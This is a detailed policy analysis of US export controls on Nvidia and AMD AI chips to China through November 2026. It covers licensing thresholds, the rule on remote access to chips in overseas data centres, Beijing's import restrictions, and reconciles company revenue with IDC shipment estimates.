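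The 2022 rule restricted only chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 could calculate as fast as the H100, so the slower links mattered mainly for training, which depends on them.

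A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended those sales with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS published the rule on October 25, 2023, and it took effect on November 17, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says that BIS kept the 2022 licence requirement for the whole of China and presented the changes as closing loopholes.

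Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the new thresholds. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, and the H20's is 4 terabytes a second, higher than the H100's. The H20 was weak for training but good for the decode stage of inference, when the model generates its answer. So Chinese laboratories could still legally buy a useful American chip for running their models.

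### The H20 in 2025

Washington closed that route with a letter to Nvidia. On April 15, 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it on April 9 that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by notifying it directly, without publishing a rule. Outsiders learned of this one because Nvidia had to tell its shareholders.

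The government reversed itself within months. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it they would grant licences, and the government issued the first ones in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but Nvidia reported that month that no regulation yet required such a payment. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement was legally uncertain. The government later took its share of H200 sales through an import duty, which avoids this problem.

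### The H200 from January 2026

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect with a rule published on January 15, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), which moved applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives two examples, Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, and AMD's MI325X, which is just below both limits with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has a TPP of about 36,000 and is still subject to the presumption of denial.

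To qualify, the exporter must certify a long list of facts to BIS:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States, there is enough of it for American customers, and making more for China will not take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product since its launch.
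- No military or intelligence user, and no organisation on the Entity List, will receive the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer has described its procedures for screening customers and its physical security.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment on American soil.

The cap grows with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The Entity List condition bars Z.ai from buying the chips or renting them in someone else's data centre. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year.

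If a buyer rents out licensed chips, neither the buyer nor its tenants may transfer model weights trained on them to any end user not named in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Publishing weights on Hugging Face transfers them to everyone, so this condition, read literally, would require BIS's permission before a laboratory could openly release a model it had trained on licensed H200s in a Chinese cloud. It would probably cover Alibaba and Tencent too, since both run clouds. BIS would have trouble enforcing the condition because nobody can tell from a weights file which chips were used to train the model. But it gives Chinese companies a legal reason to train their open models on other hardware.

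#### The detour through the United States and the 25% tariff

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes denial of licenses to ship it directly from there to China. The required laboratory testing must also take place inside American customs territory. A licensed H200 therefore travels from Taiwan to the United States and then to China.

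The importer pays a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States, which gives the government its share of the sale without taxing an export. President Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on January 14, 2026, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The importer of a chip valued at $20,000 at American customs would pay a $5,000 tariff.

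US approvals of H200 sales to China are not public, but Washington cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Renting American chips abroad before November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a controlled chip for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chip there from a Malaysian owner. Purchases and rentals fell under different parts of the regulations.

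The 2023 rule introduced a licence requirement for chip sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company operates. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to another section of the regulations as part of a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which BIS issued on May 31, 2026, confirmed that the requirement had never lapsed. Operators of genuine data centres could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

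Rental was different because BIS did not consider it an export. The agency concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The main concern then was software, and an export meant sending someone goods or code. A tenant who only runs jobs on a remote machine receives neither. The same reasoning later covered tenants who rented thousands of AI chips.

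### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) for public inspection on November 16, 2026. The rule, numbered RIN 0694-AK50, took effect on publication three days later. Like the 2022 rule, it is an interim final rule, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. It refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

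The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may matter later, because BIS must interpret and enforce wording it did not write.

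#### The new section 744.24

The new section 744.24 places a condition on the chips and does not declare that renting out a computer is an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in D:5 or Macau. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking how the chips will be used.

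Whether the control applies depends on the customer's headquarters and ownership, not on the location of the data centre. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as covering data centres in countries under arms embargoes, but the more important cases are in places such as Malaysia, where a local company rents chips to a Beijing laboratory. Chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside the section, because nobody exports or re-exports them and the regulations define a transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country.

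BIS will review these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on direct sales. Under the January rule, BIS would presume denial if Alibaba applied to buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not if a Malaysian company applied to buy the same chips to rent to Alibaba.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos each user sees, do not need a licence. They use much of the computing at companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. BIS explains in the rule that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

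#### How many H200s make a "significant" amount

The threshold is an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000. Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure includes a doubling from a technique that skips zeros. TPP excludes that gain, which leaves 1,979 trillion operations a second.

- One H200: 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP
- 757 H200s: 11,984,824 TPP, just under the threshold
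- 758 H200s: 12,000,656 TPP, just over it

The H200 usually comes in servers of eight, so an operator could provide 94 full servers without a licence and would exceed the threshold with the 95th. The chips in those 95 servers draw a little over half a megawatt. An operator providing Blackwell B200s would reach the threshold with 334 chips.

An operator could run a substantial inference business within the limit. One server of eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Moonshot's Kimi K2, so an operator could run 94 copies of that model for Chinese customers before needing a licence.

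Training is harder to fit under the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time for the final training run of V3, the model R1 is built on, on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The H800 calculates as fast as the H200, so 757 H200s would need about five months for the same run, compared with roughly two on DeepSeek's cluster. A laboratory could in theory train an older model like V3 that way, but it could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

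#### Linked sites, later changes and foreign-made servers

BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several such sites. Suppose two sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, each provide 500 H200s to Chinese companies. Each site has 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the operator links them, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

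The control also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later offers them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

American rules normally do not cover a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption, known as the de minimis rule, does not apply here, so a controlled chip remains controlled even when it is built into a server made in another country.

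#### Ninety days for existing operators

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared must obtain a licence to continue doing so within 90 days of November 19, which is by February 17, 2027. Operators who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions".

This penalty is odd, since breaking a licence requirement would normally lead to fines or prosecution. BIS probably chose it because many of these operators received their chips when BIS's position was that rental needed no licence. Punishing them for an old shipment would be difficult, but BIS can deny them new chips, which is a serious threat to a data centre that wants to replace its hardware every few years.

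A separate clause protects some shipments that were already on their way. It lasts 30 days and has conditions of its own.

#### Licences for five countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS's stated reason is that the risk of diversion is higher than normal. US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson cites reports that it agreed deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia.

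The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also said it may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or Entity List designations when governments tolerate evasion.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the country licence if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Singapore, while a local competitor must apply for a licence. The exclusion covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company still needs a licence under section 744.24 to supply Chinese customers from a foreign site above the threshold.

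The Bureau of Industry and Security had moved the other way in the Gulf, announcing in July 2026 that it was easing controls for the United Arab Emirates. The rules in force since November 19, 2026 lead to quite different treatment for the same H200:

| Transaction | Licence needed? | How BIS judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a company in China, shipped through the United States | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
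| Sale to a company in China, shipped directly from Taiwan | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Sale to a Chinese company for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Sale to a Malaysian company that will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, under section 744.24 | Case by case |
| Sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country | As a sale to a country with a risk of diversion |
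| Sale to an American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, if the exporter files reports | Not applicable |

#### Chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies can also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country subject to licence requirements. The rule affects the supply of Chinese chips and gives factories in Taiwan and South Korea more customers to check.

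The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, its category for AI model weights. That category covered only the weights of certain advanced closed models, and open-weight models could always move freely between countries. Removing it therefore changes nothing for Qwen or DeepSeek, or for an American company that wants to publish its weights.

### What is still open in the November rule

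Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as the main subjects for industry comments. It is unclear whether the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies" based in D:5 or Macau, the Wiley analysis refers to "an entity", and the rule's introduction uses both forms. If a data centre serves ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 500 H200s each, each start-up uses about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they use 79 million, more than six times the threshold.

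The exemption for recommender systems will also cause disputes. The same chips can rank videos and later train a language model, and the two kinds of system increasingly use similar designs. An operator has to know what its tenants are doing, but many operators promise in their cloud contracts not to monitor them. Morrison Foerster also considers the exemption's effect on existing data centres unsettled. A site that serves only a Chinese retailer's recommender system may not need to apply by February.

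The sharpest legal dispute is over whether earlier deployments that served Chinese tenants were lawful. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" on this question. An operator could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to argue that it needed no licence to rent out its chips. BIS could answer that the 2023 rule already covered exports "for" Chinese companies, and that chips bought to fill a Chinese tenant's order were for that tenant. The outcome matters to anyone who might face penalties for shipments between 2023 and 2026.

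Smaller details may change sooner. BIS has published instructions for the reports that American companies' suppliers must file, but warned that the instructions may change. The rule could change too, since BIS used comments on its 2022 controls when it rewrote them a year later. It is unlikely to disappear soon because it has support in Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called it an important step and said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy". This is true of Blackwell chips, but Washington had approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies.

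### What Beijing allowed

China's government has discouraged purchases of American chips without publishing a general ban. On July 31, 2025, just after Washington had agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain hidden ways to control them. In mid-August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. This advice is known only from people who had seen or heard of it.

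The restriction on state-funded data centres went further. Reuters, again citing unnamed sources, reported on November 5, 2025 that the authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. If the account is right, the instruction is the clearest Chinese equivalent of an American export rule, because it excludes foreign chips whatever their performance. It does not stop private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from buying foreign chips for data centres without state funding.

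Beijing restricted imports of the H200 directly. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in early November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months. Beijing therefore limited imports tightly but did not ban them, and the policy seems to have let leading companies have some American chips while protecting the market for Chinese ones. Ten thousand H200s have a combined TPP of 158 million, thirteen times what a foreign data centre can now rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

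The stock may well be smaller than the 600,000 chips that Reuters' sources believed. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be only $4,000 a chip if it covered the whole stock, and an H200 costs many times that. If the figure is right, most of the stored chips must have been sold in other quarters, or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales. Under the January cap, licensed exports of 600,000 would also require at least 1.2 million H200s to have gone to American customers. Even a much smaller stock would still suggest a delay on the Chinese side.

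### Which government's limit was binding

A limit on American chip sales is binding if removing it alone would increase sales. Which government's limit is binding has changed several times and differs by chip.

| Period | Chip | Washington | Beijing | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H100 | Licence required, presumption of denial | No known restriction | Washington's |
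| April to July 2025 | H20 | Licence required, sales halted | No known restriction | Washington's |
| From August 2025 | H20 | Licences available | Officials discouraged purchases | Mainly Beijing's |
| Until January 2026 | H200 | Presumption of denial | Foreign chips barred from state-funded sites | Washington's for private buyers |
| By November 2026 | H200 | Ten companies approved | Large imports withheld | Beijing's for those ten |
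| Since October 2023 | Blackwell and other chips above the January limits | Presumption of denial | Little tested | Washington's |

The H200s stored in Hong Kong are the best evidence that Beijing had become the obstacle to the chip reaching Chinese companies. American law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already passed Washington's controls, but Beijing decides whether they can cross the customs border into the mainland. Beijing would not have needed to hold them back if Chinese companies had not wanted them.

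On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. A warehouse full of undelivered chips would be enough to explain the decision, but Nvidia may also prefer to sell newer products elsewhere, without a 25% tariff or a cap.

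If Beijing eased its restrictions on buying American chips, Washington's restrictions would soon limit sales again. Only ten companies have approval, the January cap limits the total, and Blackwell chips remain unavailable. Chinese companies that cannot import enough H200s would normally rent computing power abroad, but the November rule now restricts that too. Case-by-case reviews before February 17, 2027 will determine how much they can still rent.

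## Company accounts and shipment estimates: what American chipmakers sell in China

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips to China in one quarter of 2025 and none in the next. In the autumn of 2026 it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia reported these figures to its shareholders, and American law punishes companies that mislead shareholders, so they are the strongest evidence of its sales in China. IDC estimates that 678,000 Nvidia accelerators were shipped in China in the first half of 2026, more than any other company's, although Nvidia had almost no licensed sales there at the time.

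### Nvidia's sales, quarter by quarter

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on October 25, 2026. The table lists quarters by their end dates.

| Quarter ended | Nvidia's total revenue | H20 or H200-generation sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| July 27, 2025 | $46.7 billion | None |
| October 26, 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $50 million |
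| January 25, 2026 | $68.1 billion | No H200 revenue yet |
| April 26, 2026 | $81.6 billion | Very few H200s |
| July 26, 2026 | $96.2 billion | Very few H200s |
| October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | None assumed |

Chinese companies bought American chips heavily in the quarter to April 2025, right after DeepSeek released R1, so a successful Chinese open model had not put them off. Sales stopped because Washington began to require a licence for the H20 on April 9. Nvidia said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next.

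Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s that it had in stock or on order from its suppliers and could no longer sell. The charge is a cost, not revenue, so it should not be added to the lost sales. In the following quarter Nvidia sold some of the stock to a buyer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

After the US government began to issue H20 licences in August 2025, large orders "never materialized", chief financial officer Colette Kress said in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). She put H20 sales at about $50 million, which buys about 4,000 chips at a typical reported price of $12,000. Kress blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China". The geopolitical part is easy to identify, because Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases by then. She did not say how much of the loss was due to competition, the only part to which Chinese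 models tuned for Chinese chips could have contributed.

H200 sales started slowly even after BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee on July 14 that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s and equivalent chips under the licences and called the quantity "trivial". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his remarks covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

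The $2.4 billion therefore came almost entirely from a single quarter. It can be compared with the totals that Nvidia published on November 17:

- Share of total revenue: $2.4 billion ÷ $115.8 billion = 2.1%
- Share of data-centre revenue: $2.4 billion ÷ $107.6 billion = 2.2%

The H20 had brought in 10.4% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Nvidia's sales in China fell by nearly half between the two quarters, but China's share of revenue would have shrunk even if those sales had stayed level, because total revenue grew by 163%.

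In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China. Actual revenue was $7.8 billion higher, and the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China made up 31% of the difference. Assuming no Chinese revenue is a cautious way to plan when governments are unpredictable, and does not mean that sales are zero.

### The chips in Hong Kong and the halt

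The H200s began to reach mainland China in August 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first ones. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence is understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most must stay outside the mainland. In practice that means Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

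These conditions help explain how some 600,000 H200s could build up in Hong Kong. Ten approved buyers could order 100,000 chips each, so 600,000 is within the legal maximum of one million. The technology publication The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and only for training, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

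The $2.4 billion is far too little to have paid for all these chips, and Nvidia can hardly have sold the rest in earlier quarters, because Kessler said in mid-July that almost none had gone to Hong Kong. Either Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips, or the number of chips that two people gave Reuters was too high. Nvidia did not comment.

AsiaOne reported that Kress announced the halt on a November 17 call, five days after Jensen Huang resigned, and did not say whether it was permanent. On the same call Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Commerce Department had published the text of its new rule on overseas data centres the day before. Beijing's import limits, the political mood in Washington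 and Nvidia's change of leadership could all have contributed to the halt.

The halt costs Nvidia little for now. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That 3% is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in its best quarter since the H20 ban.

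### AMD's licensed sales

The MI308, a chip AMD sells in China, has had much the same history as the H20. The April 2025 licence requirement covered it too, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million for stock and orders. The US government began to grant AMD licences in August 2025. In February 2026 AMD reported $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, 3.8% of its $10.3 billion revenue. It expected only about $100 million in the next quarter.

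For a few months AMD therefore depended more on licensed Chinese sales than Nvidia did. Its licensed sales in China that quarter were worth nearly eight times Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter before. Chinese buyers were evidently still willing to take some licensed American chips after Beijing had turned against Nvidia's.

IDC figures published in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* give AMD 4% of the accelerators shipped in China in 2025, or about 160,000 cards. If the $390 million had paid for all of them, the average price would have been about $2,400, far too low for a data-centre chip. AMD must have sold many of the cards before the April ban, or IDC must have counted cheaper products as well.

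### Where the accounts place a sale

A chip billed in one country may be installed in another and rented by a company from a third, so accurate figures for sales by country can still give little idea of where the chips are used. The best-known example is Singapore, where Nvidia billed customers for $10.2 billion of sales, 22% of its revenue, in the quarter to July 2025.

Nvidia said in its filing that customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that it almost always ships the products elsewhere. It also said that customers based in the United States had placed more than 99% of the orders for controlled data-centre chips billed to Singapore. At most about $100 million of the $10.2 billion can therefore have come from controlled chips ordered by customers based elsewhere. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls the final destination of some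 of Nvidia's revenue the biggest open question about the company.

Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters in the next quarter, so Singapore no longer has its own line. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders chips through a Singapore office, installs them in Johor and rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. The old method would count this as a sale to Singapore and the new one as a sale to Malaysia, but neither would show that the user is Chinese. If a Chinese company bought permitted chips for its own data centre in Johor, the new method would count a sale to China even though the chips never entered China.

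The change also makes older figures hard to compare with new ones. For the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, or 13% of its total. Nvidia based that figure on billing locations and included every product, even graphics cards for games. On November 17, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was opening a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. The company's reports are still the best evidence on its licensed sales, but its geographical breakdown calls for more caution.

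### IDC's count

IDC estimates how many AI accelerators each supplier ships in China. Reuters saw IDC's reports and made the figures public. The 2025 total and Nvidia's part of it come from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half* (2026). The 2025 figures for Chinese suppliers come from The Decoder, and the 2026 figures come from TechNode.

| Supplier | 2025, units | 2025, share | First half of 2026, units | First half of 2026, share |
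|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| All others, including AMD and Hygon | About 490,000 | 12% | About 440,000 | 22% |
| Total | About 4.0 million | 100% | About 2.0 million | 100% |

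The total for the first half of 2026 is about 2.0 million units, calculated from Nvidia's 678,000 units and 34% share. The approximate unit numbers are each supplier's share multiplied by that total. Hygon alone had 3%.

The market in early 2026 was no larger by units than in an average half of 2025, so Nvidia's share did not fall merely because rivals filled new demand. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, which means it shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025 and about a million in the second. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000 over the same period, but it had already shipped about half a million in the second half of 2025, so its growth since then has been modest.

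IDC names five Chinese suppliers in its published shares: Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon. Together they had 47% of the market. AMD and the six other Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks had the remaining 19%. If AMD kept its 4% share, the Chinese suppliers' total would be 62%, compared with 41% in 2025.

IDC also separates GPUs from processors designed only for AI, such as Huawei's Ascend. Radar Digital, a minor outlet relaying IDC's figures, reports in *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) that customers received 1.016 million AI-only processors in the half year. That leaves just under a million GPUs, of which Nvidia shipped more than two-thirds. AMD and the Chinese GPU makers shipped the remaining 300,000, so AMD's share of the two categories combined cannot have been above 15%.

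### Huang's 95% and the rival estimates

Before the controls, Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China, Huang told the Associated Press in an interview quoted by ABC News. If that figure is comparable with IDC's 55% for 2025 and 34% for early 2026, Nvidia's share collapsed in less than four years. The share surely fell, but Huang's number is a company estimate, and he did not say whether he meant units, revenue or computing power. Nvidia's share by revenue or computing power would normally be higher than its share by units, because its chips were faster and more expensive than its Chinese rivals'. Huang had also been lobbying against the controls, and a higher starting figure made them look more damaging.

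Other analysts estimate a much smaller share for Nvidia than IDC does. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the market in 2025, and predicted that Nvidia would fall to about 8% in 2026 while Huawei rose to about 50%.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | Not published |
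| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | 47% to 66% |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | About 8% | About 50% | Not published |

Bernstein's forecast and IDC's count cannot both be unit counts of the same cards. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing in the second half of 2026 and all its rivals doubled their first-half shipments, Nvidia's 678,000 cards from the first half would still be 15% of the year's total of 4.6 million. So Bernstein must be measuring something other than units, probably revenue, or leaving out many of the Nvidia cards that IDC includes. Huawei's 2025 share is also twice as large in Bernstein's estimate as in IDC's, which would make sense if its products are on average more expensive or powerful than the Nvidia cards IDC counts.

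The trade newspaper DigiTimes reported in July 2026 that Chinese chips had passed half of the market, although Li noted in the same article that Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models. A month later, the Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported that analysts expected the domestic share to reach 90%, which would leave American companies about the same share as Bernstein's forecast. Whether that happens depends on what Beijing and Washington allow as well as on the quality of the chips.

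### From units to computing power

Nvidia's 34% share of units shipped could represent a fifth or nearly four-fifths of the computing power, depending on which chips it shipped. IDC did not disclose the mix of chips or whether its count includes Nvidia's B200 and B300, which the United States does not allow into China, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%, shipments down 44%").

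The estimates below combine TPP with IDC's unit counts. They assume that Huawei's chips have an average TPP of 8,000, the same as the Ascend 950, and that the 750,000 accelerators not made by Huawei or Nvidia average 2,400, close to Nvidia's H20. Only the assumed TPP of Nvidia's chips changes from row to row.

| If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were | TPP of each | Nvidia | Huawei | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
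| All H20s or similar | 2,368 | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| 90% H20s, 10% B200s | 2,368 and 36,000 | 38% | 45% | 18% |
| All H200s | 15,832 | 63% | 27% | 11% |
| All B200s | 36,000 | 79% | 15% | 6% |

In the top row, for example, Nvidia's chips have a combined TPP of 678,000 × 2,368, or 1.6 billion. Huawei's have 4.6 billion and the others' 1.8 billion, so Nvidia's share is 1.6 out of 8.0 billion, or 20%. Replacing one in ten of the Nvidia chips with a B200 would almost double that share.

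The assumption about Huawei matters less. Huawei's Ascend 910C puts two processors in one package and has a TPP of about 12,000. If all of Huawei's chips had that TPP, Nvidia's share in the top row would drop from 20% to 16%.

### Why the forecasts and IDC's count disagree

Nvidia's forecasts in August and November of both 2025 and 2026 assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, yet IDC estimates that it ships a third of China's accelerators. The discrepancy began in 2025. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about a million accelerators in the second half of that year, but Nvidia sold about 4,000 H20 chips in one quarter of that period. Any explanation has to account for about 1.7 million Nvidia accelerators in the twelve months to June 2026.

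Licensed H200s cannot explain IDC's figure, because the period it covers ended on June 30, two weeks before Kessler called the H200 shipments trivial and more than a month before ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips.

Older stock can explain only part of the gap. IDC's 2025 report covered accelerator servers, so IDC may count a card when a server maker delivers the finished machine, months after Nvidia sold the chip. Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s in early 2025, and many of those chips could have gone into servers later. But Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the last quarter before the ban, or about 380,000 chips at $12,000 each. To explain the whole gap, buyers would have to have stockpiled more than four times that many.

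Nvidia's own leftover H20s were not the source either. When it sold some of them in 2025, it had to reverse part of the $4.5 billion charge, but there were no such reversals in the quarter to April 2026 and only insignificant ones in the quarter to July, according to a footnote in its August results.

Diversion certainly happens. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that they were criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of helping to move Nvidia's chips to China. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed has said that it will work "constructively" with the government. Any chips it supplied to China in 2026 would have had to come from its existing stock or from other sellers.

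Prices suggest that diverted chips do not make up most of IDC's count. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server was offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Blackwell servers were offered for more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers had been delivering hundreds of thousands of high-end chips every six months, buyers would probably have paid less, although demand was also growing fast.

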